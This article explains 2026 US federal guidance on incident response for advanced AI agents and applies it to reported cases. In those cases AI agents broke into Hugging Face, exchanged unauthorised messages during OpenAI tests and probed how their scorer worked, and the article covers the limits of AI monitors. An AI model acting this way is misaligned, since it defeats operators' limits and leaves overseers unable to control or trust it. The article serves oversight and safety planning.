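Security specialists are used to planning for failures they can't predict, which is useful even when the attacker is the company's own agent. On 16 October 2026, NIST's AI centre (the former CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on this kind of planning. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for advanced AI.

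Hale (2026) explains in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the advice is meant especially for unreleased agents and agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all testing agents with reduced safeguards when the attacks happened.

The agencies have a separate term, "control incident", for when an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator has set or undermine human oversight. Actions caused by an attacker, for example through hidden instructions or a backdoor, don't count as uninstructed. The agencies distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident, in which somebody or something puts a computer system or its information at risk. The attack on Hugging Face was both, but an agent could cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making unauthorised payments or misusing machinery.

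NIST's January request for advice covered misaligned agents only if they threatened data or computer systems. The October definition, which an intelligence agency and a cybersecurity agency helped write, drops that condition and so fits misalignment better. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that security people define the problem in a way that excludes misalignment.

#### Planning and response

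The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also advise companies to give an agent only the access it needs, prepare to stop it quickly and rehearse their response. This advice applies equally well whether the agent has a bad disposition, has misunderstood its instructions or has come under an attacker's influence, so staff can act before anyone knows the cause.

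They also want companies to decide in advance what counts as an incident or a near-miss, and how serious it is. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether the agents' messages mattered, and advised that the test could go on. A written rule covering unauthorised communication would at least have required them to record the messages and tell someone more senior.

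In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the agencies want executives who know the relevant risks to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when the tests restarted. If someone had been required to brief them first, they might have kept the tests paused for longer, though we can't know what they would have decided.

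#### Outside investigation

The agencies also encourage companies to work with independent auditors. Some critics think AI companies rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. But an incident response firm's expertise is in reconstructing a break-in and judging whether the defences were adequate. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked out that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked, which a reconstruction of the break-in might not have revealed.

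OpenAI got an outside opinion on the agents' behaviour but not on its own security, because the METR and Redwood researchers did not assess its safeguards. Someone worried that security crowds out concern about misalignment would have expected the opposite in this case.

#### Limits of the guidance

The guidance is voluntary, so it helps only if companies follow it. It is also unfinished, and the agencies list severity scores among the subjects for future work. A company that wants to rank a control incident today would have to write its own scale or use scores designed for software vulnerabilities, which don't measure how often an agent misbehaves.

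Detection is also difficult. The agencies warn companies not to rely solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there are too many records for people to read. Hiring more reviewers would help only a little at that scale. If AI monitors share the weaknesses of the models they watch, adding more of them may not help much either.

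The biggest gap is in the advice on recovering from an incident. Before restarting its agents, a company is supposed to "verify and strengthen containment". The titles of the ten practices mention collecting and analysing evidence, but not retraining the model or checking whether it still tends to make the same attempt. A company could follow the advice carefully and then restart the same model behind a better barrier, as OpenAI tried to do on 7 July.
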